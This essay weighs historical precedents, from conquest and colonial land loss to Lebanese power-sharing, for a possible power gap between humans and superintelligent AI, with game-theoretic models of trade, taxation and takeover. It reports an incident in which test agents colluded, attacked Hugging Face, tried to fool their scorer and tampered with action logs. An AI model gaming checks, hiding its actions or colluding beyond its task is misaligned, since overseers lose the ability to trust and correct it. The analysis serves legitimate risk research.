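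Neither courts nor a treaty helped Indigenous peoples much until the stronger society's morals changed. Judges in 1877 and in the 1980s reached very different conclusions about how much the same treaty mattered. In *Mabo*, Justice Gerard Brennan openly argued that the common law should not keep a rule based on racial discrimination that Australians no longer accepted. Protest, Māori votes and governments' new ability to afford redress also helped bring about the change. Redress has mostly spared private landowners, so it's hard to know how much the new moral views would have achieved if the majority had had to give up more.

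Humans could not count on a similar change in a superintelligent AI. Settlers' descendants became voters and judges, and many rejected their ancestors' views, whereas an AI might keep its original values indefinitely. That would be good for humans if those values included real concern for them, but otherwise they might wait much longer for redress than the 145 years between the Treaty of Waitangi and the law that let the tribunal examine the oldest breaches of the treaty.

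## Which precedents fit a gap between humans and superintelligent AI

The comparison below applies the same questions to ten cases. The ratings are rough judgements, because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of, say, a Māori tribe with that of the East India Company.

| Case | Capability gap and how fast it opened | What the stronger side wanted | Was it united? | Who enforced promises? | What the weaker side kept |
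|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1943–1989 | Small, shifting over decades | More of the state's offices | No | Syria, for its own purposes | Half of parliament and the presidency |
| Cyprus, 1960–1974 | Small, if Turkey's army counts | Union with Greece | Mostly | Three foreign states, two of them partisan | A separate state that depends on Turkey |
| Mexico, 1519–1521 | Moderate; the balance turned in two years | Gold, tribute and labour | Not until Cortés absorbed his rival's army | Nobody | Little for the Aztecs, limited self-rule for Tlaxcala |
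| Peru, 1532–1572 | Moderate; full conquest took 40 years | Silver and labour | Not until the late 1540s | Nobody | Self-rule in Vilcabamba for 36 years |
| Portugal in Asia, 1498–1550 | Large at sea, small on land | Trade and tolls | Mostly | Nobody | Nearly all its territory |
| Bengal, 1717–1772 | Small; the balance turned in under ten years | Trade, then taxes | Mostly | Nobody | No self-rule |
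| Japan, 1853–1911 | Large, then closing over 40 years | Trade and coal | No, several rival powers | Nobody | Independence |
| United States, 1778–1871 | Small at first, growing over generations | Land | No, settlers ignored officials | Its own courts, mostly after 1900 | A small part of the land and some sovereignty |
| New Zealand, 1840–1911 | Small; the balance turned in about 20 years | Land | No | Its own tribunal, after 1975 | About a tenth of the land |
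| Tasmania, 1803–1835 | Large, growing over 30 years | Land | Mostly | Nobody | Almost nothing; few people survived |

In nearly every row, what the weaker side kept depended on how much trouble it could still cause. Lebanese Christians, the Incas at Vilcabamba and Māori in 1840 got better terms because they would have been hard to defeat. The terms for Native nations in the United States got worse as those nations became easier to defeat. Tlaxcala is a partial exception, because Spain kept some promises to it long after Tlaxcala could no longer have won a war, though Spain still needed its people.

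Small foreign forces took over large states in Mexico, Peru and Bengal, but they needed a great deal of local help. The evidence linking the desire for land to dispossession is weaker. Peoples in the United States, New Zealand and Tasmania lost nearly all of their land, but each time to British settlers or their descendants, under similar laws and in overlapping decades, so the three cases are closer to one observation. Rulers who wanted labour or taxes could also do terrible harm, as in Peru's mines and Bengal's famine.

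Some popular lessons are based on very little evidence. Japan is the only case of a weaker side catching up completely, and Bengal is the only one in which a trading partner became the government by taking over the tax system. Courts gave something back to dispossessed peoples in three countries, but all three inherited English law and hold free elections. The cases are inconsistent on whether divisions among the stronger side help the weaker one. Rivalry among foreigners gave Japan and Vilcabamba time, but in Mexico it ended up giving Cortés a second army.

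Counting the rows would not give a valid probability, because the cases are not a random sample. Writers on AI know most of them because they are dramatic.

### How the AI case compares

In all ten cases in the table, both sides were human. The Spaniards had steel weapons, which the Aztecs lacked, but they were no more intelligent, and Aztec soldiers soon made longer spears to fight horsemen. Superintelligent AI would be further ahead of humans than the stronger side was of the weaker in any of these cases. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice.

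The gap may also open unusually fast. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, brought its forecast dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

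Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that acceleration was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

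This is a serious forecast, but its parts are not very independent. The team's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The team also cannot firmly explain why its earlier model was wrong. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was a little more cautious in October. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), he put artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, two to three years away. Even that is far less time than the four decades Japan had.

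Humans are the stronger side for now, but so at first were several of the peoples who eventually lost to Europeans. Tlaxcala could have wiped out Cortés's expedition in 1519, the nawab of Bengal drove the East India Company out of Calcutta in 1756, and Māori chiefs at first decided which Europeans could live among them.

Humans have one advantage that the Aztecs lacked. The Aztecs could not stop the ships that kept bringing more Spaniards, but AI runs in data centres that people build, power and can switch off. People may not keep this control for long. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

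Humans are divided, and an AI looking for human allies would find as many quarrels to exploit as Cortés did. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress others.

No outside party could enforce an agreement between humans and a superintelligence, and the same was true of most colonial agreements. Technology might partly make up for this. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments to one another. If similar methods let people verify what an AI would do later, or let an AI restrict its own future actions, they would ease the commitment problem in a way that no treaty with Spain could, but developers can't yet do either reliably.

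Japan escaped by catching up, which humans probably can't do. On most of these features, the AI case looks closest to Mexico and Bengal, where the local side began stronger, was divided, had no enforcer and lost its advantage within a few years. But AI would start inside human society, and its eventual lead would be much larger than that of Cortés or Clive.

### The case for conquest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development, distinguish between hard and easy predictions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It is easy to predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, but nobody can say where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Likewise, they think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but nobody can say how. They expect it to use technology that people did not know was possible,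 which they write would be "like the Aztecs facing down guns" (quoted by Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*).

This is a weak account of the Spanish conquests, because Pizarro had only about a dozen guns in Peru and Indigenous soldiers did most of the fighting in Mexico. But the argument depends on how much more capable than humans a superintelligence would be, so the Aztec example isn't essential to it.

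Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences that nobody can predict, much as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream. According to the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book also addresses the hopes that AI would keep humans as trading partners or leave them alone. The history of conquest doesn't help much in judging what a superintelligence would choose, because historians know roughly what the Spaniards wanted, whereas an AI's goals might be strange.

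In *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026), the economist James Miller points out that modest advantages were enough for Cortés, Pizarro and the few thousand Normans and allies who won at Hastings in 1066. He argues that an AI with a much bigger lead should be able to do at least as much. Miller doesn't assume that the AI would be hostile, but he thinks human preferences would stop mattering because people could no longer enforce them.

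Miller's cases of hired soldiers may be more useful than the conquests, since AI enters human institutions as a worker. Egypt's Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe, cut them off from their families and trained them as cavalry who depended entirely on the court. When a sultan died during a war, these mamluks controlled the army, the forts and the treasury, and within a few years they ruled Egypt.

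Miller's collection of disasters succeeds in showing that each kind can happen. But it leaves out the guards and regiments that served their employers loyally for generations, so it can't show how often hired forces turn on their employers. The argument from small gaps to large ones is also weaker than it seems. A bigger lead makes victory easier, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to attack, which the Normans had when they invaded England.

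### Colonial comparisons in Kissinger and Lobo

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote *Genesis* (2024) with the technology executives Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt. According to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), they open one chapter with the conquistadors in Mexico and ask whether AI might conquer humans. In this account, the Aztecs seem to have taken the Spaniards for gods, and their emperor accepted the Spaniards' advice before becoming their hostage.

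The story suits the book, which also warns that people might come to worship AI, but Townsend has shown that the evidence for it is weak. Without the story, all that remains of the parallel is a ruler who let a dangerous guest into his capital, and Moctezuma probably did that because he feared a battle close to the city.

*Book review*, a LessWrong post about *Genesis*, highlights the book's idea that people may become less of a target in future wars because they will no longer affect who wins. Being targeted less would be welcome, but humans would also have lost the ability to cause trouble, which is what usually got weaker peoples better terms.

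In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, the lawyer and ethicist Francisco Lobo writes that AI makes humans as vulnerable as the Aztecs or the Māori were just before contact with Europeans. But those two peoples had very different prospects. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell within two years of the Spaniards' arrival there, while Māori traded with Europeans on their own terms for decades.

Lobo is more persuasive about well-meaning rulers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would want weaker humans to thrive. Lobo replies that such care could become a "benign colonialism", and cites the boarding schools in Canada and Australia that tried to replace Indigenous children's culture with a Western education. People could be safe and prosperous under such an AI and still have lost the right to decide how to live. Colonial schooling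 illustrates that danger far better than the conquest of Mexico does.

### Barnett's objection and the replies

Matthew Barnett, who had criticised Kokotajlo's use of the conquistadors, made a broader complaint about AI analogies in 2024. He listed ten, including comparisons to an alien species and an engineered virus, and argued that people often choose them for the picture they evoke. Another popular analogy compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming while young but attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever.

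Barnett's own picture, meant as an illustration rather than a proof, is of AI systems born into human society. People build them to fill jobs that humans have already defined, train them on human writing, inspect them and select the ones they trust. Progress is gradual, and regulation increases as AI becomes more important. If AI develops this way, the colonial comparison fails from the start, because the Aztecs had no part in training or selecting the Spaniards who arrived.

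Some readers answered that Barnett was reasoning by analogy too. One argued that calling a view of the future a straightforward extrapolation of current trends only hides the comparison behind it and makes the reasoning harder to check. Another proposed treating analogies as weaker evidence than explicit models and reference classes, and judging a reference class by how hard it is to dispute. By that standard, power-sharing and conquest are both weak reference classes.

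A more practical suggestion was to compare the first analogy with a second plausible one and explain where AI falls between them. This works well for the colonial cases. Anyone who cites the Aztecs should have to explain why AI would not be like the Portuguese in India, who rarely got far from the coast. The same test applies to citing Japan, since Tipu Sultan also modernised his army but lost his kingdom and his life.

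Barnett is right that people pick these cases selectively and that training matters, but upbringing has failed as a safeguard before. Miller's catalogue includes the janissaries, whom the Ottoman sultans took as boys from Christian families, converted and raised in barracks so that they would be loyal only to the sultan. This produced disciplined soldiers for generations, but the corps later acquired wealth and connections in Istanbul, killed a reforming sultan and blocked changes to the army, until another sultan destroyed it in 1826. AI developers control far more of a system's training than the sultans controlled of a janissary's upbringing, though they understand much less about what the system has learned.

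### Would AI want what people have?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has compared a conflict with AI to guns against sticks. One critic replies that Europeans conquered other peoples because they were competing for land, whereas AI has no desire for land and does nothing until someone prompts it. The critic adds that the worst damage to Indigenous populations came from disease, which nobody planned. On this view, AI is more like antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people bred by using a powerful tool carelessly.

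Disease shows how much harm can happen without anyone intending it. That also weakens the point about land. Settlers in Tasmania mostly wanted grass for their sheep, and the hunger of the people already living there was a side effect. An AI could do similar harm in pursuit of almost any large goal, since computing uses land, electricity and metal. Rendall and colleagues consider this the most important concern, ahead of any hostility. They quote Stephen Hawking's example of someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme.

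At first, an AI would probably resemble a ruler who needs labour. It would need people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so it would have a reason to keep them alive and cooperative. Once machines could do that work, it would gain little from people but might still want their land. American settlers were in that position with Native Americans from the start. The nearest precedent for the shift from one position to the other is Peru, where the state protected communal land in the mining districts for as long as it needed conscripted labour.

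### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a good test of Barnett's picture and of the claim that AI does only what a prompt asks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

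Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Their main goal was to learn how an automatic scorer would judge them so that they could fool it. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and took part anyway.

This is strong evidence against the most reassuring version of Barnett's picture, in which engineering directly determines how an AI behaves. A company had trained these systems on human writing and given them a defined job, yet hundreds of them cooperated on something the company had not authorised.

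The agents did not behave much like colonisers, though, because they were after a passing score on a test that people had set and showed little sign of wanting territory or independence. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader pointed out that one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join. A closer colonial parallel is the East India Company's employees, who stretched a customs exemption to cover their private trade decades before the Company governed Bengal.

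Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. This solidarity is worrying for anyone who hopes to play AI systems off against each other. But most of the activity came from a single internal model, so the incident is weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would unite.

Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is an impression, not a measurement, but Cotra had studied the records closely. Cotra also expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A commenter on the post suggests a simpler explanation for the incident, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may be right, but the Company's employees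 were just trying to get rich, so a takeover may not require anyone to intend one.

The investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools to read it, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the agents' activity.

### Power-sharing first, conquest later

The power-sharing precedents might apply first and the colonial ones later. Humans can still switch an AI off or refuse to build it, and for a while the two sides might be nearly equal, as in Lebanon, before AI becomes the stronger side. Bengal went through a similar shift in power between 1717 and 1765, as did many Native nations between Washington's presidency and Jackson's.

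On this reading, people should settle terms before the balance of power shifts. Rendall and colleagues think that humans could stop a determined AI only before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that people can test their ideas about controlling AI only before that point, and that those ideas then have to work on the first try.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies this to trade. Under comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. But this assumes that neither can take what the other has. The post imagines a person who makes a hundred cat videos a day with resources that an AI could use far more productively. If only that day's output mattered, the AI would try to seize the resources even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, which implies that it could make more than five million videos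 with them. So trade protects the weaker side only if that side already has other guarantees.

Early terms could also benefit the AI. Degroot (2026) argues in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* that humanity and AI should each align with the other's needs. That might reduce a danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which humans fear that AI will outgrow them and AI expects humans to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

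But signing a treaty early does not solve the commitment problem. In the worked example of a sudden power shift, the rising side could credibly offer little, with or without a treaty. Spain's treaty with Vilcabamba lasted six years. Māori chiefs signed at Waitangi while they were still strong, and their descendants lost most of their land anyway.

Terms agreed now would have to keep working later without relying on anyone's goodwill. People could slow the growth of AI capabilities, as Goldstein proposes, or keep some essential machines out of AI's control. They could also try to shape what the AI wants, which no colonised people could do with its conquerors. Tlaxcala could bargain with Cortés but couldn't shape what his successors would value. If training gave an AI a lasting concern for people, that concern could protect them even after every treaty had become unenforceable. This is the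 most hopeful part of Barnett's account, although the July 2026 incident suggests that developers can't yet rely on training to produce such concern.

The stage of near-equality could also be very short. Britain won consular courts in Japan in 1858, and Japan needed 36 years to get Britain to give them up. The Lebanese reached an agreement at Taif only after fourteen years of war. If Lifland and colleagues are right, humans might have only months. They could also fail to notice the turning point. American treaties became harsher about twenty years before battles outnumbered treaties, and Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

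The idea of successive stages still fits the evidence better than either set of precedents alone. It explains why Lebanon and Mexico can both look relevant, and it shifts the debate to how long the first stage would last.

### A gap outside all human experience

The ten cases cover a narrow range of intelligence, because people everywhere have much the same brains. Conquered peoples learned their rulers' languages, argued in their courts, married into their families and sometimes voted alongside them. The cases suggest that terms get worse as the gap grows. Using them to forecast life under a superintelligence means extending that trend far beyond these cases, and it might not continue in a straight line. For instance, a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to spare humanity while giving up almost nothing, which was rarely true of settlers who wanted good farmland.

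Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They think people who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Some sceptics object that this kind of argument can't be proved wrong. One says that people who worry about AI treat superintelligence as an exception to every set of past cases, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and find a new difference whenever a precedent looks reassuring. This is a fair criticism of anyone who rejects reassuring precedents and then cites Cortés's conquest of Mexico, because a gap too large for Lebanon and Japan to be relevant is too large for Mexico as well.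 But the sceptic can't simply rely on the record of earlier technologies, since electricity and the telephone could not make plans.

Other species at least provide examples of a very large difference in intelligence. In *Genesis* and a video released with it, Mundie says that humans will no longer be at the top of the scale, and Schmidt suggests that humanity could become "the dog" to AI's human, according to Axios (2024). Dogs do much better than most animals, but they never negotiated their position, and people routinely kill strays and dogs that bite.

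The comparison with animals adds a range of outcomes that conquest lacks. People keep some species as pets, farm others, and drive others to extinction without much noticing. What happens to a species depends largely on what humans want, and no species has ever made humans keep an agreement. The survival of gorillas, for example, now depends on people leaving them enough forest.

But the comparison with ants leaves out language. Ants could do work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. People don't hire them partly because nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price. Humans could make an offer to an AI and understand the reply. People are also still choosing how to build and train AI, whereas ants had no part in designing humans.

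Being able to talk to a superintelligent AI might help humans less if sparing them meant giving up something the AI wanted. Lobo discusses *The Black Cloud*, a 1957 novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, in which a character suggests that most people would move their foot if a beetle asked them not to step on it. That sounds right, but people give up nothing by moving a foot. By contrast, Georgia still wanted the Cherokees' land even though they had a written constitution and took their case to the Supreme Court.

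## What each set of precedents predicts for human prospects

The power-sharing cases suggest that humans would keep a real say in major decisions as long as they could do AI serious damage. The colonial cases point to a wider and mostly worse range of outcomes. The Tlaxcalans governed themselves under a distant Spanish king for centuries, while British settlement nearly destroyed the Aboriginal Tasmanians. Neither set of cases gives a probability for any outcome.

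| Outcome | Closest precedent | What would make it likelier | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rule: humans and AI both hold real power | Lebanon | People can still switch AI off or withhold something it needs | AI can run mines, chip factories and power stations without people |
| Protected minority: AI rules, but humans keep some land, rights and self-government | Tlaxcala | AI keeps costly promises when nobody could punish it for breaking them | AI behaves well only when it expects people to check |
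| Taxed dependence: humans work, and AI takes much of what they produce | Peru and Bengal | AI needs human labour and expects to need it for a long time | Machines do the same work with fewer resources |
| Displacement: humans survive but lose most of their land and resources | United States and New Zealand | AI outbids people for land and electricity, or gets the rules of ownership changed | Limits on AI's use of land and energy hold even when they cost it a lot |
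| Extinction | Other species, and nearly Tasmania | AI wants resources that people can't live without, or expects people to attack it | Sparing people costs AI almost nothing, and it has some lasting concern for them |

These outcomes could also follow one another, as they did in Bengal, where a trading partner became a tax collector within a decade. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, which is slight evidence against the second outcome.

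No people in the ten cases died out completely, but this is weak evidence against extinction, because peoples who vanish leave fewer records and no descendants. The conquerors also needed the same air and much the same food as the conquered, which gave them a reason to keep a country habitable that an AI wouldn't have.

### Can trade keep the peace?

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make the most detailed argument for a peaceful outcome in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. They think these rights would make humans safer, and they don't base the proposal on AI welfare.

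Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that AI systems are currently property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals can delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to disable humans first, and humans who understand this have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs for this situation are below, with the AI's payoff first in each pair.

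| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this standard prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other keeps the peace. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 by keeping the peace.

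Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help a little, but Salib and Goldstein show that this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but then the AI would gain by attacking. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

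Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time, for example, and a court could enforce the bargain. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from an attack, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

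Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic is less secure than it looks because it ignores discounting. They suggest that including it would generally just require more rounds of trade. But if an AI values the next round at 0.99 of the present one, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 300. Trade beats attack only if the discount factor is above 0.9994 per round or the gains from each trade grow. The first condition isn't absurd, since with one trade a day it means valuing next year at about 80% of this year.

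The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, so an AI that attacks after a thousand trades loses everything it gained from them. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier gains and consider only future trades. If it expected to need people for just a few hundred more rounds, it would gain more by attacking than by continuing to trade.

Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict, they may still attack each other, because neither wants to be the only peaceful one. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by showing each side what the other intends to do.

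They also cite evidence from human conflicts. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are decent evidence that trade calms relations between groups already living under some kind of order, but they are weak evidence about trade with a partner that is rapidly becoming stronger. Bengal, for example, traded with the East India Company for about a century before the Company took it over.

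### What if the AI becomes dominant?

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to "moderate-power" AI, which could threaten humanity but would risk serious losses in a fight. They think even a superintelligent AI might belong in this category if it still gained from human work. If an AI could win with almost no losses and needed nothing from people, they accept that humans would die whether or not it had rights.

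The difficult case is an AI that starts with moderate power and uses its rights to become dominant. Salib and Goldstein offer several answers.

- The law could make an AI's rights conditional on duties. It could forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, and require it to report how it uses its computing power.
- Penalties should reflect how much a violation would help the AI gain power, because the immediate harm might be zero.
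- Humans could keep war expensive. An off switch that worked only some of the time would help, and so would a system for crippling the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover.
- AI should not get a right to privacy, to copy itself freely or to improve itself.

These measures are sensible, but most depend on courts and regulators that the AI can't capture. Salib and Goldstein explain that humans and AI can't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, no court would be left to hear the case. The same problem could arise much more gradually, as in New Zealand, where settlers wrote the land laws and staffed the court that applied them.

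They reply that, at worst, rights would delay a war that would otherwise happen at once. This follows from their payoffs, which make conflict practically certain without rights. But if people could otherwise keep control of moderately powerful AI for another ten years, letting it own property might shorten that period.

Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations. The East India Company, also a corporation, went to war in 1763 when the nawab ended its customs advantage. Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite quickly to take rights back from an AI after a frightening incident, but this may be harder than they think because the AI might by then be able to resist.

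Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are much more doubtful about bargaining. They accept that humans could make a useful deal with an AI too weak to overpower them, but expect the deal to last only until the AI can take over. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep a stable peace because each could destroy the other. If one finds a reliable way to destroy the other without being destroyed in return, that reason for peace disappears.

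Bengio and colleagues also consider examples from nature. They think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator that would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction, because companies are designing AI to do the things people do. Native species that face a much stronger competitor in the same niche tend to decline or disappear.

Bengio and colleagues add that big differences in power between human groups have usually "turned out badly for the underdog". The colonial cases broadly fit this pattern, but the paper overstates how much strength the weaker side needs. A weak party can bargain if it has something the strong one wants and can't easily take. Siam couldn't have beaten Britain or France, but it survived partly because both found a neutral neighbour useful.

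Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should not build superintelligent agents until they know how to make them safe. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Nobody in the colonial cases had a comparable option. The Aztecs, for example, had no control over whom Spain sent or what those people came to do.

A similar disagreement followed *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal. One critic accepted Fearon's point that some deal is always better for both sides than war, but argued that the deal would keep getting worse for humans as they lost the ability to resist. Eventually the AI might offer them a painless death in return for not fighting, which would still technically leave both sides better off than a war.

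The post's author replied that a weak group is easier to harm but also less worth harming. Modern people rarely think about hunter-gatherers, for instance, because hunter-gatherers don't control anything that gets in their way. This is a good answer to the fear that AI would kill people to remove a threat, but a poor one to the fear that AI would want their land. Aboriginal Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers, and colonists wanted their land because it was excellent sheep pasture.

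The author anticipated a version of this problem, noting that people destroy wild animals' habitats without meaning to harm the animals. The author replied that humans can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities, and that AI systems might protect weaker agents in case they one day become the weaker ones themselves. The last idea is speculative. European empires also rose and fell, and the prospect of losing power didn't make them noticeably gentler.

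### A ruler that taxes instead of taking everything

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic about dominant AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* begins with humans who can punish an AI for stealing, then removes their protections one at a time. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires both an impatient AI and humans who can neither punish it nor escape to a rival.

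The central case is an AI so strong that people can neither resist nor leave. It can take everything they have now, after which they will produce much less, or it can tax them every year and leave them enough to keep working. Which option is better for the AI depends on three quantities.

- S is the gain from taking everything at once.
- T is the yearly tax.
- s is the yearly return after it has taken everything.

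An AI with discount factor δ values an endless series of taxes at T ÷ (1 − δ) and taking everything at S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). It does at least as well by taxing if δ is at least (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The threshold discount factor is then 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 40 ÷ 0.1 = 400 from taxing and 100 + 90 = 190 from taking everything, so it taxes. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 gets 80 from taxing and 110 from taking everything, so it takes everything.

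Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It would behave like a calculating autocrat, and might limit its own powers so that people felt safe enough to produce more. Thompson also warns that training AI to care only about the short term could backfire, since an impatient ruler takes more.

Under this forecast, humans would be taxed and dependent, and could be quite miserable. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave humans, and argues only that it would avoid cruelty that reduced their output. The model also treats humanity as a single producer, but an AI that needed ten million electricians and miners would have a reason to look after them, and not necessarily anyone else.

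### When the resources are worth more without the people

Thompson's result depends on T being larger than s, which means that people always yield more than their resources would without their willing work. Suppose instead, in a variation that is not in Thompson's paper, that the AI can use the seized mines, farmland and power stations itself and gets 50 a year from them. The threshold becomes 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, and no amount of patience protects humans, because a discount factor can't be more than 1.

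| Yearly return after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing to pay |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.20 |

Patience now makes things worse for humans. The AI gains 70 more by taking everything than by taxing if its discount factor is 0.5, and 150 more if it is 0.9. A long-lived AI would care a great deal about the better yearly income, just as a settler family planning to farm for generations had more use for land than a trader passing through.

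Humans could try to hand over more. If they could give up 55 a year and still survive, the threshold would fall to 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9, and a patient AI would leave them in place. The outcome therefore depends on whether people using those resources could produce a bigger surplus for the AI than the AI could produce without them. An AI that far exceeded the best humans, and had capable robots, would probably produce a bigger surplus on its own from most resources.

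An older economic model, from *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018), has a similar result. In this model, stronger agents can take resources from weaker ones. If an AI is stronger than everyone else and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them.

Gans nevertheless finds one reason for hope. An AI that wanted more power might have to build a second AI that specialised in getting it, and the second one could then rob the first. That risk might deter the first AI from building the second. The argument assumes that an AI can't safely make itself stronger, and it fails if people have already built a powerful one.

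Salib and Goldstein identify much the same condition in their discussion of human labour. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because that half hour is worth $500 to her. People could similarly be worth hiring even if AI were better at every job. But the accountant doesn't use up the lawyer's time, whereas people might use up whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of specialised chips, it can give people food and electricity in return for work and save its chips for more valuable tasks. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive is a waste, and Salib and Goldstein think it might let them "starve in the dark".

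A very capable AI might escape an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, as some suggest, but an AI with a large enough goal would find a use for the extra energy too.

Thompson also considers whether competition between AI systems could protect humans. If several systems control different territories, people can flee from one that takes too much from them, which gives each system a reason to take less. This works only if the systems don't cooperate and want more people, and a system has little reason to welcome refugees if machines do all the work in its territory.

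The other protection is refusing to produce a surplus. In a model that Thompson adapts from a study of banditry in precolonial Africa, people make only enough to live on, so there is hardly anything to steal. Anyone who wants more has to pay in advance. That can work against a raider who can't force people to work, but Spain could, and it used the mita to draft men for its mines. Neither protection helps much if the AI wants the land people live on.

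### Did needing workers protect them?

A labour-seeking ruler has a high T and a low s, since a silver mine produces nothing without workers. A land-seeking ruler has a high s, because settlers can farm the land themselves. Thompson's model, with the variation, therefore predicts that people under labour-seeking rule will mostly stay where they are and pay, while people under land-seeking rule will lose their land.

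That fits where people ended up living. Spain protected communal farmland in Peru's mining districts, and most Bengalis kept farming in Bengal, while Māori and Native Americans lost nearly all their land. Michigan fits too, since most of its Native population managed to stay where fewer settlers wanted to farm.

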